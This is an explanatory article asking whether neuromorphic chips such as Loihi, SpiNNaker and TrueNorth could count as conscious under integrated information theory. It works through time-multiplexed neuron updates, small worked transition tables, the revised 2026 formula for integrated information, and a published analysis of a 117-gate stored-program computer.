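# Do Loihi, SpiNNaker and TrueNorth differ from conventional computers under integrated information theory?

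## How the chips run neurons, and what integrated information theory asks of them

Intel's Loihi, IBM's TrueNorth and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker are neuromorphic chips, digital hardware that borrows some of the brain's organisation to run networks of simulated neurons. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Whether the three chips differ from conventional computers under IIT is an open question.

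IIT's developers have reached a conclusion about conventional computers but have left neuromorphic hardware undecided. In a conventional computer, a processor fetches the program and its data from memory. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argued that such a machine would experience next to nothing even while it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. On their view, the transistors have causal powers but the simulated brain has none of its own. They suspected that the transistors would divide into a great many tiny causal systems, each with almost no consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same prediction and adds that it holds whatever software the machine runs.

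Both works allow that other hardware could be conscious. According to the 2021 paper, a silicon brain could be conscious in the same sense as a human being if its causal structure were similar enough to that of a natural brain. In an endnote, Tononi and Koch saw no reason why a neuromorphic model of the brain, built in hardware rather than run as software on a digital computer, could not one day approximate our level of consciousness. The abstract of Koch's talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* goes further, stating that human-level consciousness *requires* neuromorphic architectures. More recently, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, limited its negative verdict to classical computer designs and proposed a model of a neuromorphic computer as the next system to analyse.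 There appears to be no published calculation of integrated information for Loihi, SpiNNaker or TrueNorth, so a verdict on them has to be derived from the theory's published rules.

"Neuromorphic" covers machines that work in very different ways, though, and what matters for IIT is what the hardware physically does.

### One time step on a digital core

A spiking neuron is a model neuron that adds up its inputs over time and sends a brief all-or-nothing signal, a spike, when the total passes a threshold. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems* (Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri, 2021) traces the simplest version to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. In this version, the total is a voltage across the cell's membrane, which incoming current builds up and which resets after each spike. A common variant adds a leak, so the voltage gradually drains away and recent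 inputs count for more than old ones.

Running such a neuron takes only a few numbers: the current total, the threshold, the leak, a weight for each incoming connection (how much a spike on it adds or subtracts), and an address for outgoing spikes. A digital neuromorphic chip stores these numbers in its cores. Each core has its own memory and its own update circuit or processor, and handles many neurons. Simulated time advances in steps, and the core updates each of its neurons once per step. A step usually represents about a millisecond, a timescale close to that of biological neurons, according to *Forward Table-Based Presynaptic Event-Triggered Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2016).

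*RANC* (2020), which describes a reconfigurable design of this kind, gives the cycle in enough detail to follow:

1. Spikes from other neurons arrive on the core's input lines, and the core records which lines are active.
2. The core reads the first neuron's numbers from memory. In RANC a single memory word holds all of them, weights included, so one read is enough.
3. The circuit adds the weights of the active lines to the neuron's total, applies the leak, and compares the result with the threshold.
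4. If the total has passed the threshold, the circuit resets it, and the core builds a spike packet, a short digital message with an address in it, and sends it out over the chip's network.
5. The core writes the new total back to memory and returns to stage 2 for the next neuron. After the last neuron it idles until the next time step.

In this example, four neurons, A to D, share one circuit. Each has a threshold of 10 and no leak, and spikes have just arrived on input lines 1 and 3.

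| Neuron | Total in memory | Weight of line 1 | Weight of line 3 | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | fires, resets to 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | silent |
| C | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 | silent |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | silent |

The circuit loads A's total of 7, adds 4, finds that 11 is over the threshold, and resets the total to zero. The core sends a packet and writes the zero back to memory. The circuit then loads B's total of 2, and no part of it is involved with A any longer. Until its next turn, A exists only as a zero in memory, stored with some weights and an address.

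Now suppose A's packet carries the address of input line 2 on the same core, and B's weight for line 2 is 5. In the next time step the core finds line 2 active, the circuit loads B's 7 and adds 5, and B fires. A has influenced B, although no wire connects them. The influence went from the shared circuit into a packet, through the network to the core's record of active lines, and back into the shared circuit, which by then was doing B's arithmetic.

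Engineers call this arrangement time-multiplexing: one physical circuit serves many neurons in turn, and memory holds each neuron's state between turns. A, B, C and D are virtual neurons, meaning that they exist on the chip as stored numbers that a shared circuit updates. The word "virtual" describes the engineering and does not by itself settle how IIT treats them. Frenkel and colleagues report that nearly all digital neuromorphic designs work this way, because sharing the circuits usually cuts the silicon area by a factor of ten to a thousand. Sharing also lowers the maximum throughput, but this rarely matters unless the designers want the network to run more than about ten times faster than biology.

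The details vary from chip to chip. In RANC, the core makes one pass through its neurons per time step and collects all the incoming spikes for each neuron. *MorphIC* (2019) describes a chip on which each spike from a neuron on the same chip instead sets off a pass through all 512 neurons of the receiving core, one after another. *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (2020), a survey, describes a generic core that works similarly. It loads the weights of the downstream neurons, updates those neurons in sequence, and continues until it has processed every spike from the previous time step. TrueNorth and Loihi use custom circuits for the updates. SpiNNaker's neurons share ordinary processors running programs, with 18 ARM cores on each chip. Frenkel and colleagues class it as a "distributed von Neumann" machine, meaning many copies of a conventional design.

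Packets also differ in which address they carry. Some carry the address of the neuron that fired, and the routers use a table to look up where to send the spike. Others carry the destination's address, so the routers need no table, but the neurons need memory to store the destinations. Even analog chips send their spikes digitally, so the packets alone do not distinguish Loihi, SpiNNaker and TrueNorth from other neuromorphic hardware.

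In a brain, every neuron is a separate cell with its own membrane and synapses, and all the cells change at the same time. In an analog chip that keeps its neurons fully parallel, every neuron has its own circuit, in which a physical quantity such as a voltage represents the running total of the neuron's input.

Marshall and colleagues expect neuromorphic systems to suit integrated information better than conventional computers do because, they write, neuromorphic architectures lack bottlenecks, the central components through which causal influence has to funnel. This expectation has limited application to the three chips, because a circuit that serves hundreds of neurons in turn looks very much like a bottleneck. For practical tests they name BrainScaleS, which Frenkel and colleagues list among the analog systems. A good result for BrainScaleS would be little evidence about a chip that processes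 its neurons in turn.

### Cause-effect power and the five postulates

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed integrated information theory. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he held that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information. His centre has done much of the development since, and *Integrated Information Theory Wiki* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) calls the theory a work in progress.

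Integrated information theory is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* sets out objections from functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, and from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the philosopher John Searle. *The Problem with Phi* criticizes the theory as a whole. Hoel (2025), who had earlier written papers on integrated information with Tononi, counts theories based on causal structure among those that fail the requirement to be falsifiable and non-trivial in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*.

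Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) give a full account of the current version, IIT 4.0, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience and look for features that no experience could lack. For each feature they state a postulate, a requirement that the physical basis of the experience has to meet.

All of IIT's postulates rest on cause-effect power. In IIT, something exists physically if other things can change it and it can change other things, or as Albantakis and colleagues put it, if it can "take and make a difference". An investigator establishes this by putting the units of a system into each possible state and recording what follows. The results form a transition probability matrix (TPM), which gives the probability of each next state for every current state. For an artificial system, the TPM can be derived from the design without running the experiment.

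The five postulates are as follows.

- **Intrinsicality.** An experience exists for whoever has it. The system must therefore have cause-effect power over itself, and effects on the outside world or on an observer do not count.
- **Information.** An experience is this particular one. In its current state, the system must pick out one particular cause state and one particular effect state for itself.
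- **Integration.** An experience is a single whole. The system must pick out its cause and effect as a whole, in a way that no division into separate parts can reproduce.
- **Exclusion.** An experience has definite borders. The system must be one definite set of units, with none left out and none added, at one definite grain. The grain is the size of the units and the length of time over which they act.
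- **Composition.** An experience has structure. Subsets of the system's units must have causes and effects of their own within the system, and these can overlap.

The first four postulates determine which things in the world are candidates for consciousness, and the corresponding measure is system integrated information, written φs. Informally, one takes a set of units in its current state and measures how strongly that state constrains the set's own past and future. One then cuts the set into parts where the cut weakens this constraint least, and φs is the amount of constraint lost. If some cut removes none of the constraint, φs is zero and the set is only a collection of units.

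The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a digital camera. The camera's light sensors record a picture that is informative to a person, but no sensor affects any other, so a cut between them changes nothing. Together, the sensors have zero integrated information, however detailed the picture.

A complex is a set of units with a higher φs than any other set that overlaps it, and IIT identifies complexes with the physical substrates of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair is integrated to some degree. But each brain contains a set of neurons that is far more integrated than the pair, so IIT implies that there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair. In a small network that Tononi and Koch analysed with the 2014 version of the measure, five small groups of units scored 0.19 each and the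 larger system made up of them scored 0.03, so only the five groups were complexes.

Once φs has fixed the borders of a complex, the composition postulate applies inside them. A subset of units with an irreducible cause and effect within the complex forms a distinction, and distinctions whose causes or effects overlap form a relation. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information. The sum of these values is structure integrated information, Φ, which IIT takes as the quantity of consciousness.

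Under IIT, the answer to whether a system is conscious is therefore rarely a plain yes or no. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience. When IIT's proponents deny that a computer is conscious, they mean that the machine as a whole is not a complex, and they allow that small pieces of it may be complexes with very low Φ. The question for a neuromorphic chip is whether a large part of the hardware forms one complex with a high Φ, or whether it breaks up into small complexes as a conventional computer does.

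### Why identical behaviour can get different verdicts

A system's behaviour is the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Its TPM is more detailed because it records how every unit affects every other unit. Circuits with different internals can produce the same behaviour.

Tononi and Koch note that for any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps. Unrolling the loops, with a new layer of units for each step, is one way to build it. The journal version of *Consciousness* explains why the unrolled network has zero integrated information. Its input layer takes all its causes from outside, and its output layer has no effect on the rest of the network, so neither can belong to a complex. Once those two layers are excluded, the same reasoning excludes the next layers in, and so on until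 none are left. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which network had feedback, yet under IIT only that network can have an experience. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, reached a similar result for a small stored-program computer and the system it simulated.

The four-neuron core can be compared in the same way, although nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A second chip could give A, B, C and D each their own circuit, with a wire from A to B and the same weights. Given the same input spikes, the two chips would produce the same output spikes at every time step. But on the second chip, an investigator could set the state of A's circuit directly and watch B's circuit respond. The first chip has no separate circuit for A, only memory cells that hold A's total, an update circuit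 shared by all four neurons, and the machinery that carries packets. The two chips have different physical units and so different TPMs, and IIT's whole assessment follows from the TPM.

That does not yet prove that the shared core scores lower. Under IIT, several small units, or several successive updates of them, can count as one larger unit if they meet certain conditions. A virtual neuron, with its memory cells and its turn on the circuit, might conceivably meet them.

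## Modelling the chip: physical units, updates and noise

An assessment under IIT starts from a TPM, and a neuromorphic chip seems to have two. One would describe the network of spiking neurons that the chip runs. The other would describe the hardware's memory cells, logic gates and latches (one-bit stores that hold a signal until the circuit uses it). The choice matters because a simulated network can be densely interconnected while the hardware is not.

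### Why the model describes the hardware

Tononi and Koch hold that the analysis should cover the computer's physical components, not the brain it simulates. A simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer running the simulation, and in the same way, they argue, a simulated brain has only a simulated Φ. They expected the physical components to form only tiny complexes, working at the speed of the machine's clock, because each gate has few wires going in and out.

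In an endnote they apply this to an extreme case, a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a very long tape. They suggest that all of its causal power would be in the moving head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. A neuromorphic core with a single update circuit and a long memory full of neurons is fairly similar.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues mainly against the claim that digitally simulated brains are not conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) set out a more technical challenge from the philosopher David Chalmers. IIT describes a system's causal structure as a probabilistic automaton, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Some of these automata have a Φ above zero, and a conventional computer can implement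 any of them. IIT also requires us to look at every subsystem and every level of abstraction and keep whichever has the most integrated information. Chalmers therefore asks why the computer doesn't inherit the automaton's Φ.

Campero and colleagues argue that Φ is low at every level of abstraction, because all influence between the automaton's virtual parts passes through physical parts such as the serial processor.

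In computer science, a machine implements an automaton if its states can be mapped to the automaton's states and its transitions match the automaton's. IIT's TPM also records what affects each unit. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three systems, each of three binary units, that all count to eight by stepping through the same cycle of overall states. One forms a single complex with a high Φ. Another has the same φs but fewer distinctions, and so a lower Φ. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two small complexes. A list of overall states and transitions therefore has no Φ until we specify which physical units carry the states.

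That deals with part of Chalmers's question but leaves open whether a virtual neuron could qualify as a macro unit, IIT's term for several small units, or several successive updates of them, treated as one. The processor's role in mediating the influence does not by itself rule this out.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws a similar contrast between an algorithm, which may be full of mutual dependencies, and the hardware running it, which passes data one way, in sequence, through shared parts. It predicts that neuromorphic hardware will do better where one component both stores and processes a value, as in a memristor, a device whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The cores of Loihi, SpiNNaker and TrueNorth instead keep memory close to the update circuit but separate from it.

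### The TPM of a shared circuit

A very small core is enough to show what a hardware TPM looks like. Take four one-bit units:

- **A** and **B** are memory cells, which hold the running totals of two virtual neurons.
- **L** is a latch, which holds 1 if the last neuron to take its turn fired.
- **T** is the turn counter, which is 0 when it is A's turn and 1 when it is B's.

Each neuron sends its spikes to the other with a weight of 1, and fires when its total reaches 2. At every tick of the clock, the shared circuit adds the latch to the total of the neuron whose turn it is. If the result is 2, the circuit resets the total to 0 and puts a 1 in the latch, where the other neuron will find it. Otherwise it writes the new total back and puts a 0 in the latch. Then the counter flips. (A real core would usually hold the spike until the next time step. Here it arrives one tick later, which saves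 some units.)

The table gives the next values of A, B and L for every starting point.

| A, B, L now | Next, if it is A's turn | Next, if it is B's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

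In the row 1, 0, 1 on A's turn, A's total is 1 and a waiting spike makes it 2, so A fires. Its total goes to 0, the latch keeps a 1 for B, and on the next tick B's total rises to 1.

With the counter included, the system has 16 states, so the full TPM is a 16-by-16 grid of probabilities. Each row has one 1 and fifteen 0s. Four of the states never occur while the circuit runs by itself, because in them a neuron that has just fired still has a total of 1. They have rows anyway, since a TPM records what would follow if an investigator forced the system into each state.

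Albantakis and colleagues assume that a system has finitely many states, that it updates in discrete steps, and that each unit's next state depends only on the system's previous state, not on what other units do during the same update. A clocked digital circuit fits these assumptions well. The model is still a simplification, because the adder has no unit of its own and appears only in the rules for A, B and L. Ideally, IIT starts from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, which would mean a unit for each gate or transistor and a much shorter update, but Albantakis and colleagues concede that practical models will fall short of this. Including the counter and the latch has a precedent in Marshall and colleagues' model of a small conventional computer, which has units for the registers, the clock, and the multiplexer that selects which signal goes through.

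In this TPM, the counter affects the other three units, but nothing affects the counter except itself. Cutting its inputs from the others therefore changes nothing, so under IIT's published rules any set that combines the counter with another unit has a φs of zero. That makes the counter a background unit for the rest. This conclusion is derived here and is not a published result.

Now suppose it is A's turn. Over the next tick, A and L affect each other, and nothing affects B. The previous tick was B's turn, so B and L affected each other, and nothing affected A. IIT requires a system to be integrated both forward and backward in time, and takes the weaker of the two. A and L were not integrated over the previous tick, and B and L are not integrated over the next, so no set of two or more units has a φs above zero. Random errors in A, B and L would not change this, because they add no connections.

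The result holds for updates of one tick. Over two ticks, both neurons are updated. If A goes first, its spike can reach B on the second tick, but a spike that B then sends is held in the latch and does not reach A until the third. With the latch included, however, the three units form a loop over two ticks, in which A affects B, B affects the latch, and the latch affects A. The macro-unit conditions again determine whether two ticks may count as one update.

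Real cores also store weights, thresholds and addresses, and SpiNNaker's processors store programs. All of these are additional memory cells. Adding a weight bit to each neuron in the small core, so that a spike counts only if the bit is 1, gives the model 6 units and 64 states. Each weight bit keeps its value from tick to tick. Loading a different network onto the chip changes these bits, which moves the system to another row of the same TPM.

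Software still matters because φs depends on the current state. While A's weight bit is 0, the latch cannot affect A. Software can switch the circuit's existing connections on or off, but it cannot add new ones.

### Circuits without a global clock

Loihi has no global clock. In a clockless circuit, each stage starts when the stage before it signals that its data are ready, so different parts of the chip finish at different times, and those times vary. The chip as a whole therefore has no obvious moment at which it enters its "next state".

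If the chip is sampled at regular intervals, the stored bits are not enough to predict what comes next, because that also depends on how long ago each stage started. This is a known problem for IIT. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that the formulas need the probability of each next state given the present state alone, so the TPM is not uniquely specified if a system's future also depends on its earlier history. IIT compares a system across all grains, so they hold that a single grain with this kind of memory leaves the result undefined. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) reached the same conclusion about the 2014 version of the theory. One possible fix is to treat all past histories as equally likely, but the result does not always converge as the histories get longer.

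A modeller has a few options for a clockless chip, each with a drawback. Sampling more finely helps, but a gate halfway through switching has a voltage between 0 and 1, and Barrett and colleagues note that IIT cannot handle continuous quantities unless they have precise limits. Counting events instead of time would let one part of the chip make many updates while another makes none, whereas IIT requires a definite grain. The practical option is to analyse an equivalent clocked circuit, though the result then describes that circuit rather than the chip itself.

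Barrett and colleagues also observe that people have calculated Φ only for toy systems made of indivisible binary units with no memory of earlier states. A clocked digital chip is closer to such a system than a brain is, because engineers designed it to behave like one. The objection still applies to some degree, because a memory cell consists of several transistors and the theory requires a search over all possible grains, which nobody has worked out how to do.

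### The 2026 formula and reliable hardware

The other choice is which formula for φs to use. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) revises the 2023 version in a way that matters a lot for digital chips.

The 2023 formula measures how strongly a system's current state favours one particular next state. If that next state has probability *p*, and would have probability *q* on average over all the states the system could start from, the score is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). Mayner and colleagues call this intrinsic specification. They add a second requirement, intrinsic differentiation, which equals −log₂ *p* and measures how far alternatives to the favoured state remain open. They apply both measures to the past as well as the future, and φs cannot exceed the smallest of the resulting numbers.

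Take one binary unit that keeps its state with probability *p* and flips with probability 1 − *p*. On average each state has a probability of one half, so specification is *p* log₂(2*p*). A single unit has no parts to cut it into, and the past gives the same numbers as the future, so

φs = min{*p* log₂(2*p*), −log₂ *p*}.

| *p* | Specification (the 2023 score) | Differentiation | φs under the 2026 formula |
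|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999998 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score peaks at a *p* of about 0.744. A perfectly reliable bit, which got the highest possible score in 2023, now gets nothing.

The argument for the change concerns intrinsicality. An investigator can set a perfectly reliable bit to 0 or 1 and watch it stay there. Left to itself, though, a bit in state 1 can only have been in state 1 before and can only remain in it. The alternative exists only for the investigator, so the bit makes no difference to itself. The paper presents this as a conceptual argument. The 2023 formula rested on the same postulates, which suggests that the postulates do not fully determine the mathematics.

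The two versions give different results for the four-unit core when A is 1, the other three units are 0, and it is A's turn. Under the 2023 formula, A, B and the counter each score 1 on their own and the latch scores 0, so the core contains three separate one-bit complexes. Under the 2026 formula, every unit scores 0 and there are no complexes. Some states of the core have two possible pasts, but the scores are still 0 because the future is always certain and the formula uses the smaller of the past and future values.

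Real chips are not deterministic, since heat or radiation occasionally flips a bit. When the chance of an error per update is a very small number *e*, the single-bit score is about 1.44*e*. A memory cell that failed once in 10¹⁵ updates would have a φs of around 10⁻¹⁵. Engineers space the voltage levels well apart and test their chips to keep *e* small, so better engineering lowers the score under the 2026 formula.

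Size offsets this a little. If the bits err independently, their differentiation adds up, so a million bits that each fail once in a million updates have a joint ceiling of about 1.44. If each fails once in 10¹⁵ updates, the ceiling is about a billionth. The bits must also be integrated, so the actual value may be lower. Mayner and colleagues find that larger systems can in principle reach higher values, but their best cases use units far noisier than digital logic. In a six-unit network with adjustable randomness, φs was highest at an intermediate setting, and differentiation became the limiting factor only as the network became more deterministic.

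Some neuromorphic chips can deliberately add randomness to their neurons, but randomness from a pseudo-random generator does not count as indeterminism. In a common design, the generator is a row of bits that shift one place at each update, and the circuit fills the empty end by combining some of the old bits. The output looks random to anyone who cannot see the row, but the row is part of the hardware, and once the model includes its bits, each state again has exactly one successor. Treating the generator as background does not introduce indeterminism either, because IIT fixes background units in their current state when calculating a system's effects. A source driven by physical noise might count, depending on whether the noise is truly indeterministic. Mayner and colleagues look to quantum mechanics for indeterminism, and they acknowledge that the interpretation of quantum mechanics is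 disputed.

They also say that indeterminism can appear at coarser grains, even when the fine-grained dynamics are nearly deterministic. A macro state groups many micro states, which may lead to different next states. Suppose a neuron fires when its stored total passes 10. The total is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and a spike arrives that adds 4. The neuron will fire if the total was 7, 8, 9 or 10. The hardware is deterministic, but someone who records only "fired" or "silent" sees a 40% chance of firing. Fluctuating influences from background units during a long macro update have a similar effect.

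This could let a digital chip recover some differentiation, though perhaps not if it is strictly deterministic. To qualify as a macro unit, a group of micro units must have a higher φs than any smaller set inside it. In a strictly deterministic circuit, every φs value is zero under the 2026 formula, so no group would qualify. Mayner and colleagues do not discuss this case, and the conclusion assumes that their formula applies inside the test for macro units, as it does in their example.

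That example has two noisy AND-like units, and earlier work on macro units used it to show that a macro unit can beat its parts. With the revised formula, the macro unit wins only when the noise level is above 0.096, so it no longer wins in the original version, where the level was 0.05. A change of formula made without computers in mind can evidently change which grain wins, and the case of a virtual neuron depends on the grain.

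### The proposal to model a neuromorphic computer

In their 2025 proposal, Marshall and colleagues plan to model a neuromorphic computer, derive its TPM from the design, and have it simulate a small target system. They would then find the complexes in both systems and compare their cause-effect structures, meaning the distinctions and relations within each complex. They also want to make both systems genuinely indeterministic and tune the computer until its coarse-grained behaviour matches the target's.

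They list three possible outcomes: the neuromorphic computer might have a negligible cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the system it is simulating, or a rich one that resembles that system's. Only the last would support the idea that simulating a brain on such a machine reproduces something of the brain's experience. The four-unit core falls under the first outcome, at least at the grain of one tick.

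The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Getting the TPM is easy for an artificial system, but computing φs means searching over sets of units, ways to cut each set, possible cause and effect states, and grains. Four units have 15 non-empty subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Conventional computers are easier to analyse than this suggests, because their bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues expect neuromorphic machines to lack bottlenecks and so to need the full calculation. They propose approximations with measured errors, tested on networks small enough to solve exactly, and statistical estimates of φs from random samples of states and cuts.

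Chips with shared update circuits may take less computation to analyse than the machines the proposal is meant for. Because all influence between A and B in the small core goes through one latch, one can identify the zeros by hand, and the score stays low.

The project does not seem to have published a result as of December 2026. That April, Barrett and colleagues wrote that nobody had computed IIT's measures on a realistic model of any physical system. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, from September, still treats greater integration in neuromorphic hardware as a possibility and gives no calculation.

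## The reference case: a small conventional computer analysed in full

Comparing a neuromorphic chip with a conventional computer under IIT requires an analysis of the conventional computer. Findlay and colleagues provided one in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They modelled a small stored-program computer made of logic gates, had it simulate an even smaller system, and applied IIT to both.

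The simulated system, or target, has four gates called P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117. Marshall and colleagues, all four of whom worked on the study, describe how the computer works out one step of the target:

1. Four data registers (small stores), P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the target's current state.
2. The program and instruction registers hold the target's TPM as a table of which state follows which. For four deterministic gates, a full table has 16 rows of four bits.
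3. The multiplexer combines the current state with the table to get the next state, and buffer units store the result.
4. When the clock allows it, the data registers take over the new state from the buffers.

One round takes eight updates, and the data registers hold the old state until the round ends. Someone who checked them every eighth update would see the same sequence of states as in the target, indefinitely. In this sense the two systems are functionally equivalent.

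### One complex against 24

The target's four gates form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and splits into 24 complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6. Even if those complexes included all 117 units, they would average fewer than five units each.

Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 21.01 for a tightly connected system of three units, more than three times the Φ of any piece of the computer. The values for the 24 pieces cannot be summed into a Φ for the whole computer, because IIT treats each complex as a separate entity.

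According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which also reports the experiment, the pieces with a φs above zero include the memory registers and the clock. Their structures are unrelated to the target's and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

Findlay and colleagues checked this with a second target, four units called W, X, Y and Z that follow Rule 110. In this rule, each cell in a row of on/off cells takes its next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. The new target's cause-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's structures stayed simple and much the same. So a computer can behave differently while its structure barely changes. Two targets are a small sample, but the wiring supports generalising from them, because a new program changes only the stored bits, as in the four-unit core.

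The result concerns what IIT implies and cannot show that IIT is right. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) presents the computer as a toy model, meaning a deliberately simplified system for exploring a theory. She argues that only human experience can validate a theory of consciousness.

### Why the computer breaks up

Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to bottlenecks and modular design. The steps below are derived from IIT's rules and the published description of the computer. The 2023 formula tests a cut by replacing the signals on the severed connections with random 0s and 1s, each equally likely, and measuring how much less likely the system's favoured next state becomes.

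The clock is excluded for the same reason as the turn counter in the four-unit core. Assuming it runs freely, as clocks in simple designs do, nothing else in the computer affects it, so it can only be a background unit for the rest.

The data registers drop out too. For seven updates in eight, a data register keeps its value whatever its inputs are. On the eighth, the registers take in the buffers' values, and a loop runs from the registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back. But φs is the smaller of the values for the past and the future, and the registers were only holding their values during the previous update. The loop that carries the entire simulation therefore never counts as one system at the grain of a single update.

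The multiplexer isolates the stored bits it is not selecting. Suppose it chooses between two bits, K₀ = 1 and K₁ = 0, and currently selects K₀, so its output is certain to be 1. Replacing K₀'s signal with a coin toss lowers the probability of a 1 to one half, a loss of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Replacing K₁'s signal with a coin toss leaves the probability at 1, so the loss is log₂ 1 = 0. K₁ makes no difference to anything else at that moment, so any larger set that includes it has zero integrated information. In a table of 16 rows of four bits, only the row that matches the current state affects the output, and the other 60 bits, like K₁, make no difference.

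A bottleneck also weakens whatever integration remains. If a gate outputs 1 for exactly half of its possible input patterns, severing it from all its inputs loses one bit, however many inputs it has. To find the weakest cut, IIT divides each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever, so this cut looks weaker when there are more units upstream. In a densely connected network, by contrast, separating two large parts disturbs many units, and the losses add up.

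The modular layout also reduces integration where signals run only one way, for example from the program to the multiplexer. One of the three systems that count to eight splits in two for this reason. Albantakis and colleagues explain that its unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none back.

### A checklist for other chips

These features suggest six questions to put to any chip.

| Question | The 117-unit computer | Consequence under IIT |
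|---|---|---|
| Does some part drive the others without being affected by them? | Yes, the clock | That part cannot share a complex with the others |
| Do stored values mostly just hold? | Yes, in the data registers | A cell that is only holding its value is cut off from its inputs |
| Does a shared circuit take one input at a time? | Yes, the multiplexer | Inputs that are waiting their turn drop out |
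| Does influence between large parts pass through a few units? | Yes | A cheap cut separates the parts |
| Do modules send signals one way only? | Yes, from the program onwards | The modules fall into separate complexes |
| Does loading a new program change only stored bits? | Yes | The result hardly depends on the software |

One-way driving, idle storage and one-at-a-time selection each give the sets involved a score of exactly zero, while a bottleneck only lowers the score. These results depend on the grain, because the small computer's data registers do affect one another over eight updates.

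### Regrouping the gates into larger units

This dependence on the grain is the most serious challenge to the result. If eight updates count as one, and P′, Q′, R′ and S′ count as the only four units, their TPM is identical to the target's, so they would appear to have the target's φs and Φ as well.

Marshall and colleagues considered treating gates, registers or whole processing units as black boxes. They report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure, because the larger units that meet IIT's conditions do not correspond to the parts that do the simulating, and because the bottlenecks still rule out a complex with high Φ. According to *Only what exists can cause*, a background unit may mediate the influence of only one larger unit. This condition seems decisive here, because one multiplexer in this computer mediates for all four data registers.

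*Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, Tiny Blue Dot's description of the research project behind the study, says that the conclusion holds however one groups the gates in space and time. The study's abstract makes a weaker claim, that the conclusion does not depend on the simulated system's function. The 117 units have too many possible groupings to check one by one, so the stronger claim must rest on a general argument, and it is only as secure as IIT's conditions on larger units.

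### What the 2026 formula does to the comparison

The study predates the revised formula for φs, which Mayner and colleagues first circulated in October 2025, so its figures use the 2023 version. Marshall and colleagues describe both the newer requirement and the 24 complexes in one paper, but they do not recalculate the complexes.

Under the revision, every φs in both systems falls to zero because they consist of deterministic gates. The computer's 24 small complexes would disappear, as would the target's single large one. Neither the computer nor the system it simulates would be conscious, so the experiment would no longer show a contrast between them. This is a derivation, and nobody appears to have published the recalculation.

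Adding noise should restore the contrast. Suppose each of the target's gates gives the wrong output one time in ten, independently of the others. The most likely next state then has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the intrinsic differentiation on the effect side is −log₂ 0.66, or about 0.61. The target's φs can then be above zero, but no higher than 0.61. Similar noise in the computer's gates would not make it a single system, because random errors add no connections. The conclusion that the whole computer is not a single system is therefore more robust than the figures for its pieces.

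### From 117 gates to real processors

Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer's structure would not become richer however large it grew or whatever system it simulated, because the features that break it up would remain. *Only what exists can cause* also states that size and complexity make no difference, but leaves aside "fully neuromorphic computers" and quantum computers. Albantakis says, a little more cautiously, that computers do not *typically* have structures resembling those of the systems they simulate. Findlay and colleagues extend the conclusion to a computer that imitates human behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

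Real processors differ from the model in ways that matter for the checklist. Data can determine which instruction comes next, programs can overwrite memory, and many chips adjust their clock speed to the workload. So it is not strictly true that nothing affects the clock or the program in a modern processor.

The argument about unselected inputs applies much better to a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory that reads 64 bytes in one tick. It reads 512 memory cells out of about 69 billion, and the rest have no effect on anything outside themselves during that tick. Any larger set that includes one of these unread cells has a φs of zero, even if the processor can write to that cell. At the grain of one tick, nearly all of the machine's memory therefore can't be part of a larger complex, whatever the program.

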